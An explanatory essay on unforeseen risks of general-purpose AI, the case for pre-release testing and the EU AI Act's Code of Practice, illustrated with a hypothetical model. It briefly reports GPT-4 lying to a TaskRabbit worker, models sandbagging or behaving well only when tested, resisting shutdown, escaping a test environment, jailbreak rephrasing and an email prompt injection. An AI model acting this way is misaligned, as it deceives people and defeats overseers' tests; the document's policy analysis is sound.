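# Unforeseen risks of general-purpose AI and the extra testing that law requires

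## What makes a model general-purpose, and what an unforeseen risk is

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on broad data that can competently do many distinct tasks and be built into many companies' products. One such model may draft letters, write software, translate, and answer questions about the law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these models with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The difference between the two is a matter of degree. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a model limited to biology as general-purpose if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and draw up treatment plans.

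A model is only one part of the system people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built by joining several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Researchers often use the older term "foundation model" for a general-purpose model, and "frontier model" for one at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

A model's breadth matters for safety because safety checks usually start from a product's intended use. Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and an assessor can estimate neither without some idea of who will use the product and how. An unforeseen risk is a possible harm that nobody had identified when the developer decided to release the model. Narrow products carry such risks too, but there are reasons to expect more of them from broad models.

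### Assessment by intended purpose

A product-safety assessment has four main steps. The maker states the intended purpose, lists the ways the product could do harm in that use, tests for each, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the work as a loop in which engineers use the results to change the product or add a safeguard, and they say it continues after the product reaches the market.

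European law builds on the first of these steps. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics used to drain or reinforce ground. The technical standard a manufacturer must meet depends on whether the fabric is meant for roads or dams. Consumer law works similarly. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, took over this idea. Its definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, base a system's purpose on what the provider (the company that develops the system and places it on the market) writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

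The maker of a CV-screening tool might state that employers will use it to rank applicants for office jobs in one country. Because the tool only scores CVs for that stated use, the list of hazards is fairly short. The tool may rank women below equally qualified men, as Amazon's did when it filtered out CVs that contained the word "woman". It may misread foreign degrees, or recruiters may trust its scores too much. The maker can design a test for each hazard. For example, it can run the same CV twice with only the name changed, and it can watch recruiters use the scores. It then compares the results with limits it set beforehand, and either sells the tool or repairs it. Under the 2023 draft of the AI Act that Boine and Rolnick analysed, testing did not need to go beyond what the intended purpose required.

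A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. If its developer sells access to anyone, a school might use it to tutor pupils, a software firm to write code, and members of the public to ask about their medicines.

The model's purpose is hard to state. "Replying to requests in text" covers all of these uses but rules out almost nothing. The developer could list tutoring, coding and medical questions as separate purposes, but it trained the model before it had these customers and may have others next month. Boine and Rolnick argue that the draft's rules for high-risk systems assume developers choose a purpose before building a system, whereas here the system came first.

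The list of hazards for a general-purpose model is therefore open-ended. As a tutor, the model may explain long division wrongly or simply do the homework. As a coding assistant, it may write code with a security hole, and when answering a medical question, it may give the parent of a small child an adult dose. Listing these hazards would require people from different professions, and perhaps none of them would think of a pupil who asks, halfway through a chemistry lesson, how many of her mother's tablets are safe to take.

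Even if the developer has a list, testing against it requires a pass mark and a sample of users, and both depend on the use. A programmer may tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in advice on drug doses, because faulty code often fails visibly when someone runs it. Testing a model on pupils' questions reveals little about how well it would answer questions from chronically ill people. Boine and Rolnick add that meeting the requirements of each use would take different methods and datasets from the outset, which would defeat the point of building a single model.

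The last step is to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The maker of the CV tool decides this for one use, while the developer of the language model decides it once for every use, including uses that nobody has invented yet. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this arguably the hardest step for general-purpose models. They don't expect developers of the most advanced AI to be able to look up a threshold in a technical standard that legislators have approved, as engineers in a mature field may be able to do. The school could go through the four steps itself for tutoring alone, but it would need the developer's information about the training data and the model, and Boine and Rolnick think schools and local administrations are unlikely to have the resources.

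### How abilities arise that nobody specified

The developer cannot fill these gaps by consulting a specification, because nobody specified the model's abilities one by one. A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text. It predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous number of examples. The text contains worked sums, computer programs and records of chess games, and a model that has picked up some arithmetic will predict the next figure of a sum better than one that has not. The adjustments therefore favour arithmetic even though no one specified it. GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, and Boine and Rolnick think it probably learned from games described in its training data. In later stages, people or automatic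 checks reward good answers, which refines the model and can add further skills. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear.

An early and full account of why such models are hard to characterise comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey to which more than 100 people contributed and which introduced the term "foundation model". They gave three reasons:

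- The set of tasks that the model can perform is large and unknown.
- The range of possible inputs and outputs is vast, since almost any sentence or image may go in or come out.
- The model's behaviour and its failures are less confined to one domain.

These reasons correspond closely to the problems with the four steps. A statement of purpose cannot cover unknown tasks. Any set of tests covers only a small fraction of the vast range of inputs, and failures that cross domains make the list of hazards unreliable.

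Bommasani and colleagues' main example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that turned out to be able to write short pieces of mostly working computer code. It could also take on a new task from only a description in the user's request, an ability called in-context learning, which its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Bommasani and colleagues saw no general method for determining in advance whether a model would have a given ability. Narrow models can also be hard to understand. For example, an image classifier can give very different results for two pictures that look alike to a person. But they argued that with a broad model this difficulty applies to every task, and it is also hard to find out what the tasks are. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the argument depends more on the range of tasks a model can do than on how well it does them, and later models have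 a wider range.

### Terms for testing

Testers distinguish a model's *capabilities*, which are what it can do when someone sets it up to do its best, from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do of its own accord. GPT-4's capability at chess, for example, is weak. Sycophancy is a propensity to flatter users or confirm their beliefs even when that makes the answer inaccurate. A model doesn't always do what it is capable of, so one that can find the mistake in a user's business plan may still praise the plan.

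An *affordance* is something in a model's setting that lets it act, such as a tool or a permission. A language model by itself can write a plan for finding a house in Houston, but it needs access to a computer interface to carry out the search. Developers gave this kind of access to ACT-1, an early model built to act on such requests. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effects depend on what it can do, the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it. If they are right, testing the model by itself covers only part of the danger.

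A *model evaluation* is any structured test of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. For example, psycholinguists give a language model two versions of a sentence, one with a particular grammatical error, and check whether the model consistently picks the correct version. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews, for instance, depended on whether the prompt used the phrase "her sentiment" or "my overall feeling", so a tester who tried only the worse wording would have underrated the model. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. A red team might repeatedly rephrase a request for weapon-building instructions until one version gets past the safeguards.

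### Four sources of surprise

A harm that nobody listed may come from an unknown ability, an unplanned use, a behaviour nobody trained the model to show, or an effect that arises only when the model interacts with other systems or many users. Distinguishing these sources is useful because a search suited to one can miss the others.

GPT-3 had an unknown ability to program, which was fairly harmless at the time. If the unknown ability had been finding flaws in banking software, everyone with access to the model could have used it before anybody thought to test for it.

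An unplanned use may rely on an ability that is already known. Researchers have used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and that some American judges and probation officers have relied on. Narrow models can also be put to unplanned uses. In another case that Boine and Rolnick describe, researchers took a model built for discovering drugs, changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and obtained 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons. This suggests that breadth is not the only source of unforeseen risk.

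An untrained behaviour is a way the model uses abilities it has. In 2023 a team led by Elizabeth Barnes tested how far GPT-4 could get with a plan to hire someone through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to help it get past the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Ordinary text is full of excuses, so it is unsurprising that the model could produce one, but the test showed that it could produce a false one in the course of a task. A single episode shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

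Some effects depend on how people and institutions use a model, as well as on the model itself. Suppose that most employers in a city screen applicants with tools built on the same model. An applicant whom the model underrates would be rejected by all of these employers instead of just one, even if every tool had passed its own test. Sienicki and Sienicki, in a conceptual paper, argue more generally that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that a problem in one widely used system can affect many users at once. Users' attachment to a model can also cause harm. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had become so attached to it that they grew depressed and suicidal when the company removed its romantic behaviour. A tester who read the chatbot's replies one at a time would have been unlikely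 to predict this.

Real incidents often mix these sources. In 2023, lawyers submitted briefs containing cases that a chatbot had made up. Invented material is welcome in a short story, but it did damage here because the lawyers used it in court.

### New instances and new kinds

Unforeseen risks also differ in how close they are to dangers already listed. A risk may be a new example of a listed danger, such as an unfamiliar variety of malware when "help with malware" is on the list, or it may be a kind of danger that isn't listed at all. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses "unknown unknowns" for harms that are unknown and possibly inconceivable, with a probability that nobody can quantify.

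The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A CV tool that marked applicants down for a career break would have been a new instance of a danger under "employment", but the distress of the Replika users didn't fit any of the eight areas.

Once a developer has listed "malware" as a risk, it can hire specialists to try hundreds of variants, including ones that no one has described before, and more effort will probably find more of them. If a kind of risk isn't on the list, nobody has a particular reason to commission a test for it. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend checklists because they make an assessor much less likely to overlook a risk. They also warn that their own long catalogue is not exhaustive, and offer it as a starting point for finding further risks.

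Whether a danger counts as a new kind or as a new instance of a listed one depends heavily on how finely the list is divided. The Replika case is a new instance if the list has the heading "psychological harm". Nearly every danger is a new instance under "harm to people", but that heading is too broad to help anyone design a test. A workable rule is to count a danger as a new instance if a competent tester, working from the entry as written, would have had a fair chance of finding it, and as a new kind if the tester would have had no reason to look there.

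A developer's hazard list may also omit a risk that someone else has already foreseen. For example, Boine and Rolnick include among the potential harms of general-purpose systems one that the legal scholar Ryan Calo imagined in 2013, in which a friendly computer makes a remark about itself to get the user to reveal personal information. Such a risk is not unforeseen in the strict sense, and a developer who missed it can find it through wider reading and consultation.

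## The case for testing broad models before release

If nobody can list all the dangers of a broad model in advance, a regulator can require the developer to search for them before release. The main argument for such a duty comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities, policy institutes and a law firm. It defines "frontier AI" models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

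### The argument in steps

1. As broad models become more capable, they could cause severe harm through misuse or accident.
2. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release (the "unexpected capabilities problem").
3. Developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm (the "deployment safety problem").
4. Models can spread rapidly, including to people whom no regulator can reach (the "proliferation problem").
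5. Rules for known users in sensitive sectors, such as law enforcement or power supply, will therefore miss some of the most severe risks.

Conclusion: the law should also place duties on developers, including thorough testing before release and further assessment afterwards.

The deployment safety problem was already familiar in 2023. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. An attacker may also hide instructions in material the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient could contain text that makes an email assistant send the recipient's data to the attacker. Harm also often depends on context the developer cannot see, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

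Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one someone else has trained costs far less. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can then remove the safeguards or train the model further. Seger and colleagues accept that open release of software and AI has mostly done more good than harm so far, and object to it only for some highly capable models.

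### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Much of the support for the claim that models can have unexpected capabilities comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that builds such models. The paper argues that developers can predict how well a larger model will do on average, but not which particular things it will be able to do.

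Some of a model's performance can be predicted from scaling laws, which relate its average error in predicting text to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. If all three grow in step, the error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by roughly the same proportion. Performance on many practical tasks tends to improve as the error falls. Performance on a single task can depart from this trend because each task is a tiny part of everything a model does, much as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average.

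Three-digit addition is a clear example of how sharply an ability can improve as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another name for weights) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Researchers disagree about how much of such a jump comes from the way testers score the answers.

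An ability can also stay hidden because nobody has asked for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for that one purpose, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic they liked. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use a language model for this task. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, the program that some American courts use. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The data contain errors and biases, so these figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a court. But the models had a questionable ability that nobody had intended to give them,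 and their accuracy rose with size.

Predictability also gives companies a reason to keep building. A company that can estimate the average gain from a larger model can justify the expense, even though it doesn't know everything the model will do. The paper predicted that this would lead to more releases despite the uncertainty.

They proposed that developers red-team their models before release, using both fixed sets of difficult inputs and people who hold long conversations with the model, and plan how to change the model in response. They also wanted tools that search for new capabilities, since a fixed test measures only abilities that somebody already knows about. The test results would mainly help a developer repair its model. They suggested that voluntary good practice could later become standards and law, but did not set out conditions under which a developer must hold a model back.

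### Why rules for known users are not enough

Suppose a law requires every electricity company to check an AI model before using it in a control room. The company checks that the model reads its instruments correctly. If the model also has an undiscovered ability to find flaws in control software, a saboteur can use it without the electricity regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues think sector rules are valuable but cover too few of the people who might do harm.

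The undiscovered ability makes the other two problems worse. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with malware, but has no reason to train refusals for an ability it doesn't know about. The paper therefore calls for safeguards that might also stop unknown dangers. A developer may also publish a model's weights, or protect them poorly, because nobody has realised they need protection. By the time someone discovers the ability, criminals or hostile governments may have a copy.

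Supporters of pre-release testing want oversight to begin during development because a thief can take a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or test them with paid testers first.

### Models that could be dangerous

The definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, as well as those known to have them. If the duty to test applied only to models already shown to be dangerous, a developer could avoid it by never running the test. The 2023 paper did not consider any released model dangerous enough to cause the harms it described, but it still advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be, because nobody could predict when a model would reach that level. It excluded narrow models built for dangerous purposes, which it left to more targeted laws.

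A model's abilities can also grow after its release. Customers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised data. They may connect it to a search engine or a calculator, or build it into a larger program. They may also word their requests better. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" improved some models' performance on difficult problems, but researchers demonstrated the value of this kind of prompting only after GPT-3 had existed for many months. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. An assessment made at release may therefore be out of date a year later, even if the model itself has not changed.

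### Four minimum standards

The white paper proposes four standards that every developer of a frontier model should meet, and suggests that they would also suit other foundation models.

The developer would first carry out a thorough risk assessment. It would test the model during and immediately after training for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. A capability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If clear instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

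Outside experts would then examine the model. They would need experience with advanced models, enough access to test this one under realistic conditions, and adequate time and money. A shallow examination can create false confidence. The experts' findings should go to the public or to a regulator, with sensitive details protected.

The results would determine how the developer may release the model. The white paper illustrates this with four levels of risk:

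| Result of the assessment | Example | Possible rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, and limits on who may receive the weights |
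| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines and could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning, or release for beneficial uses only |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, and possibly deletion |

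Finally, the developer would monitor the model after release. It might repeat a lighter version of the assessment every three months and before each large update, collect incident reports, and tighten the restrictions if the risk had grown. It would also need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

The paper cites an earlier survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before release. The survey measured support for the practice and gave no evidence that it works. The paper also discusses requiring licences to release, and perhaps to develop, frontier models. It would limit these to activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, and it describes licensing the systems of 2023 as possibly excessive.

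### From test results to decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains in more detail what a developer should do with its evaluation results. Seven of its authors also worked on the white paper, so it extends the same case more than it independently supports it. Its examples of "extreme" harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

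"Model evaluation for extreme risks" divides the tests into two groups. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and they look for nine abilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and long-term planning. Alignment evaluations measure how inclined the model is to cause such harm, for example whether it resists being shut down. The paper suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when put to harmful use by a malicious user or by the model itself. A developer could then release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

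Before training a large model, a developer would study smaller models for warning signs. It would then test the large model at regular intervals during training. A worrying result might lead the developer to pause, change its methods or train a weaker model instead. After training, the developer and outside auditors would assess the model again. The developer would first release the model on a small scale, then expand the release as evidence of safety accumulated. The test results would also determine how strongly the developer must protect the model from theft, and what it should report to regulators and other developers.

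Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they acknowledge weaknesses in their scheme. Testers may not think of every route to disaster. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests without making them cleaner on the road. The scheme also leaves out harms that depend especially heavily on how a model interacts with society, because tests of the model alone reveal less about them.

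### Where "could be dangerous" stops

Taken literally, "could be dangerous" covers almost any new broad model. A regulator cannot narrow the phrase simply by setting a minimum probability of harm, because the likelihood of a frontier model's effects is uncertain, as *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* points out.

Anderljung and colleagues offer several ways to limit which models are regulated. A regulator could exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. It could also take the most capable model known to be safe as a baseline and regulate only models likely to exceed its capabilities. They note that a model trained with less computing power than the baseline model may still be more dangerous because it has better training data or a new algorithm. The baseline approach is also circular, because calling the baseline model safe requires confidence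 that testers have found its dangerous abilities, and the argument starts from the claim that such abilities can go undetected.

Their treatment of uncertain cases suggests a more practical limit. A model in the second row of the table could move to "no severe risk" if perhaps 12 months of monitoring produced no clear evidence of severe danger. That decision would rely on experience as well as tests, but a new tool or a better way of prompting could still be reason to reconsider it.

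Some of the white paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, so that a regulator would not have to judge danger first. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the two approaches. A frontier defined by ability moves as the field advances, whereas one defined by danger will eventually include models far behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a definition based on ability and covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This makes it clear when coverage ends, but a model can drop out merely because its competitors have improved. As the paper acknowledges, the definition also leaves out systems that are dangerous in one field but mediocre in general.

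*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capabilities, without a fixed threshold. The possibility of danger can justify testing a model, but a legislature still has to decide how many models to test, and for how long, by weighing the cost of testing against the harm it might prevent.

### Testing or only caution

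The unexpected capabilities problem combines the claims that dangerous abilities are hard to predict and that they are hard to detect in the finished model. Testing the finished model is the obvious remedy if the abilities are only hard to predict. But if they are also hard to detect, tests will miss some of them, which strengthens the case for other precautions.

How much testing reduces risk depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90 of the dangerous models, 910 models pass and 10 of those, or about 1%, are dangerous. If it catches only 50, 950 pass and about 5% of those are dangerous. If it doesn't cover that kind of ability, every model passes and the proportion stays at 10%. The argument for a testing duty therefore depends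 on tests having a fair chance of finding the dangers that matter. It also depends on developers acting on the results, or on a regulator that can make them do so.

The timing of testing depends mainly on whether a model can spread beyond its developer's control. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them, so it has to find any dangers first. Even then, Seger and colleagues note, later fine-tuning and new connections to other systems can change the model's behaviour in ways that nobody could have tested. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can release it gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so it can learn more from use. Anderljung and colleagues agree that gradual release has been one of the main ways of discovering what models can do. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company discovers some abilities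 only after deploying a model to a million people.

That remark counts against relying on pre-release tests alone. For dangers nobody has thought to test for, the argument gives more support to precautions that don't require identifying the danger first, such as gradual release, strong security and smaller steps between model generations. The paper recommends all of these in addition to testing. But one can accept that new abilities may appear at the frontier without supporting strict limits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shares that expectation, yet judges that the benefits of the systems then available probably outweighed their marginal risks.

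### The authors' doubts

Anderljung and colleagues admit that identifying risks in advance is "far from straightforward", and ask for evidence on which assessment methods work. They are also unsure how dangerous advanced models will become, how soon, and whether they will help attackers more than defenders. Part of their plan assumes that training will remain expensive. If millions of people could build a frontier model, supervising a handful of companies would achieve much less, and it might be better to regulate how models are used and strengthen society's defences.

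They also worry about side effects. Compliance costs could slow useful innovation, companies might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments could abuse the power to block a model. Licences might concentrate power in the companies that obtain them, and those companies could influence the rules because regulators need their expertise. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the danger of concentrated power is a reason to reject strict licensing and surveillance of models. The white paper treats it as a danger that good design and competition policy could limit.

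Legislators have more often started with measures to gather information. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that many rules for frontier models have focused on evaluation, transparency and reporting, although some also require developers to classify models by risk and take precautions suited to that risk.

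## What EU law requires of the most capable general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to search for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report on them. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, was based on the intended purpose of AI systems and contained no such duty.

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed extending some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted separate duties for foundation models. The final law, in force since August 2024, keeps the rules for particular uses and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties on model developers already apply, but some of the rules for particular uses do not. For example, organisations that use certain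 high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Definitions and duties

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

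Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

"Systemic risk", in Article 3(65), has three elements:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society at large.
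- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Experts dispute the merits of this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do; have a policy for respecting copyright; and publish a summary of the training material. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, a provider who publishes a model under an open licence may be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless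 the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. The article doesn't state how many tests to run or what level of risk is unacceptable.

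The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this another way. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third covers models with systemic risk, and its English text is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

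### A hypothetical model under the Code

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which can write software, operate a computer and work on a task for several hours without help. The company has signed the Code, and plans to sell other firms access to Heron and build it into its own assistant. Training took more than 10^25 operations, so the company has notified the Commission.

Before release, the company needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It also runs a full assessment before release, and quick tests at points it chooses throughout the model's life, such as each time the computing power used for training doubles.

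**Listing the risks.** The company begins with five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole (Measure 2.1). Among the examples that the chapter gives are major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. The company also looks at past incidents, at similar models, and at any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It then decides which of the risks it has collected are systemic. It must include four risks in any case:

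- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:* the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation:* someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

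Suppose hospital pharmacies start using Heron to order drugs. After a rumour of a shortage, hundreds of copies of Heron might order early and cause a real one. Someone at the company still has to think of this risk, even though it fits under the "public health" heading and the chapter mentions interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of danger.

For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about (Measure 2.2). In a cyber offence scenario, a criminal gang might use Heron to break into a hospital's network. In a loss of control scenario, Heron might leave its test environment and attack an outside company to complete a task. The company also gathers information, such as forecasts and expert interviews, and estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be a range of figures or a rough rating such as "moderate".

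**Testing the model.** The company must use state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, including open-ended testing (Measure 3.2). For cyber offence, testers might build an imitation hospital network and ask Heron to break in. They might then give it loosely worded jobs on the same network and check the records for anything odd, such as a password it copied but didn't need.

Appendix 3 sets standards for this work. Testers have to draw out at least as much of Heron's ability as the relevant criminals could, and give it the kinds of tools that customers are expected to connect. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal may hide an ability. For most risks and test methods, the appendix gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for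 designing, running and analysing the tests. This is guidance, so a company could justify a shorter period.

Qualified outsiders who do not depend financially on the company must also test Heron. The company can go ahead without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

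**Setting a limit.** The company divides each of the four specified risks into measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level that Heron has not reached (Measure 4.1). In the imitation network, the levels might be finding a flaw, getting in, and taking over the whole network. The company then adds a safety margin, because users may later find better prompts or connect better tools. If it considers a takeover unacceptable, it might stop the release when Heron takes over the network in one attempt out of 50 (an invented figure). Under the chapter, the company chooses both the limit and the margin and must justify them.

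**Deciding whether to proceed.** The company may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must hold Heron back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company makes this decision itself and doesn't need a licence from the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a rule of thumb that sounds stricter, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not market it (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

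**Reporting to the AI Office.** By the day of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any reports by outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing Heron over the next six months. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later, so the AI Office may receive the full evidence only after customers have started using the model.

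**Monitoring after release.** The company has to monitor Heron's behaviour and effects (Measure 3.5). It might collect users' complaints, pay people who find faults, or search public forums for signs of misuse. It also gives a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 working days. While Heron is among its most capable models, the company updates the Model Report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must also update the report when new evidence undermines its reasons for accepting the risks.

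If Heron contributes to a serious incident, or the company has good reason to suspect that it did, Measure 9.3 sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Result of the incident | Deadline after the company learns of Heron's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
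| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The public receives much less, because the company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2). The company may also remove commercially sensitive details from them.

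### How far the duties reach the unforeseen

The word "foreseeable", which appears in Article 3(65) of the Act and in its recitals (introductory notes), seems to exclude the unforeseen dangers that make broad models hard to regulate. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to, any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in areas such as major accidents and public health.

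The wording covers some risks that a provider didn't foresee. An "actual" effect counts even if nobody expected it, although by then the harm has begun. "Reasonably foreseeable" normally refers to what a careful provider would expect, so a company can't escape the duty by failing to consider a risk. Under Article 3(65), a risk can also qualify because of the model's reach rather than its foreseeable effects. Some dangers that even a careful provider would miss still fall outside the wording.

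Another part of the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, may exclude more risks. Much weaker models than Heron could order drugs. If their orders could cause the same shortage, the company could argue that the risk is not systemic, even if it had foreseen every detail. Harms that come from many people relying on one model often depend more on the number of users than on the model's ability. Under the chapter, a model's reach can contribute to a systemic risk, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

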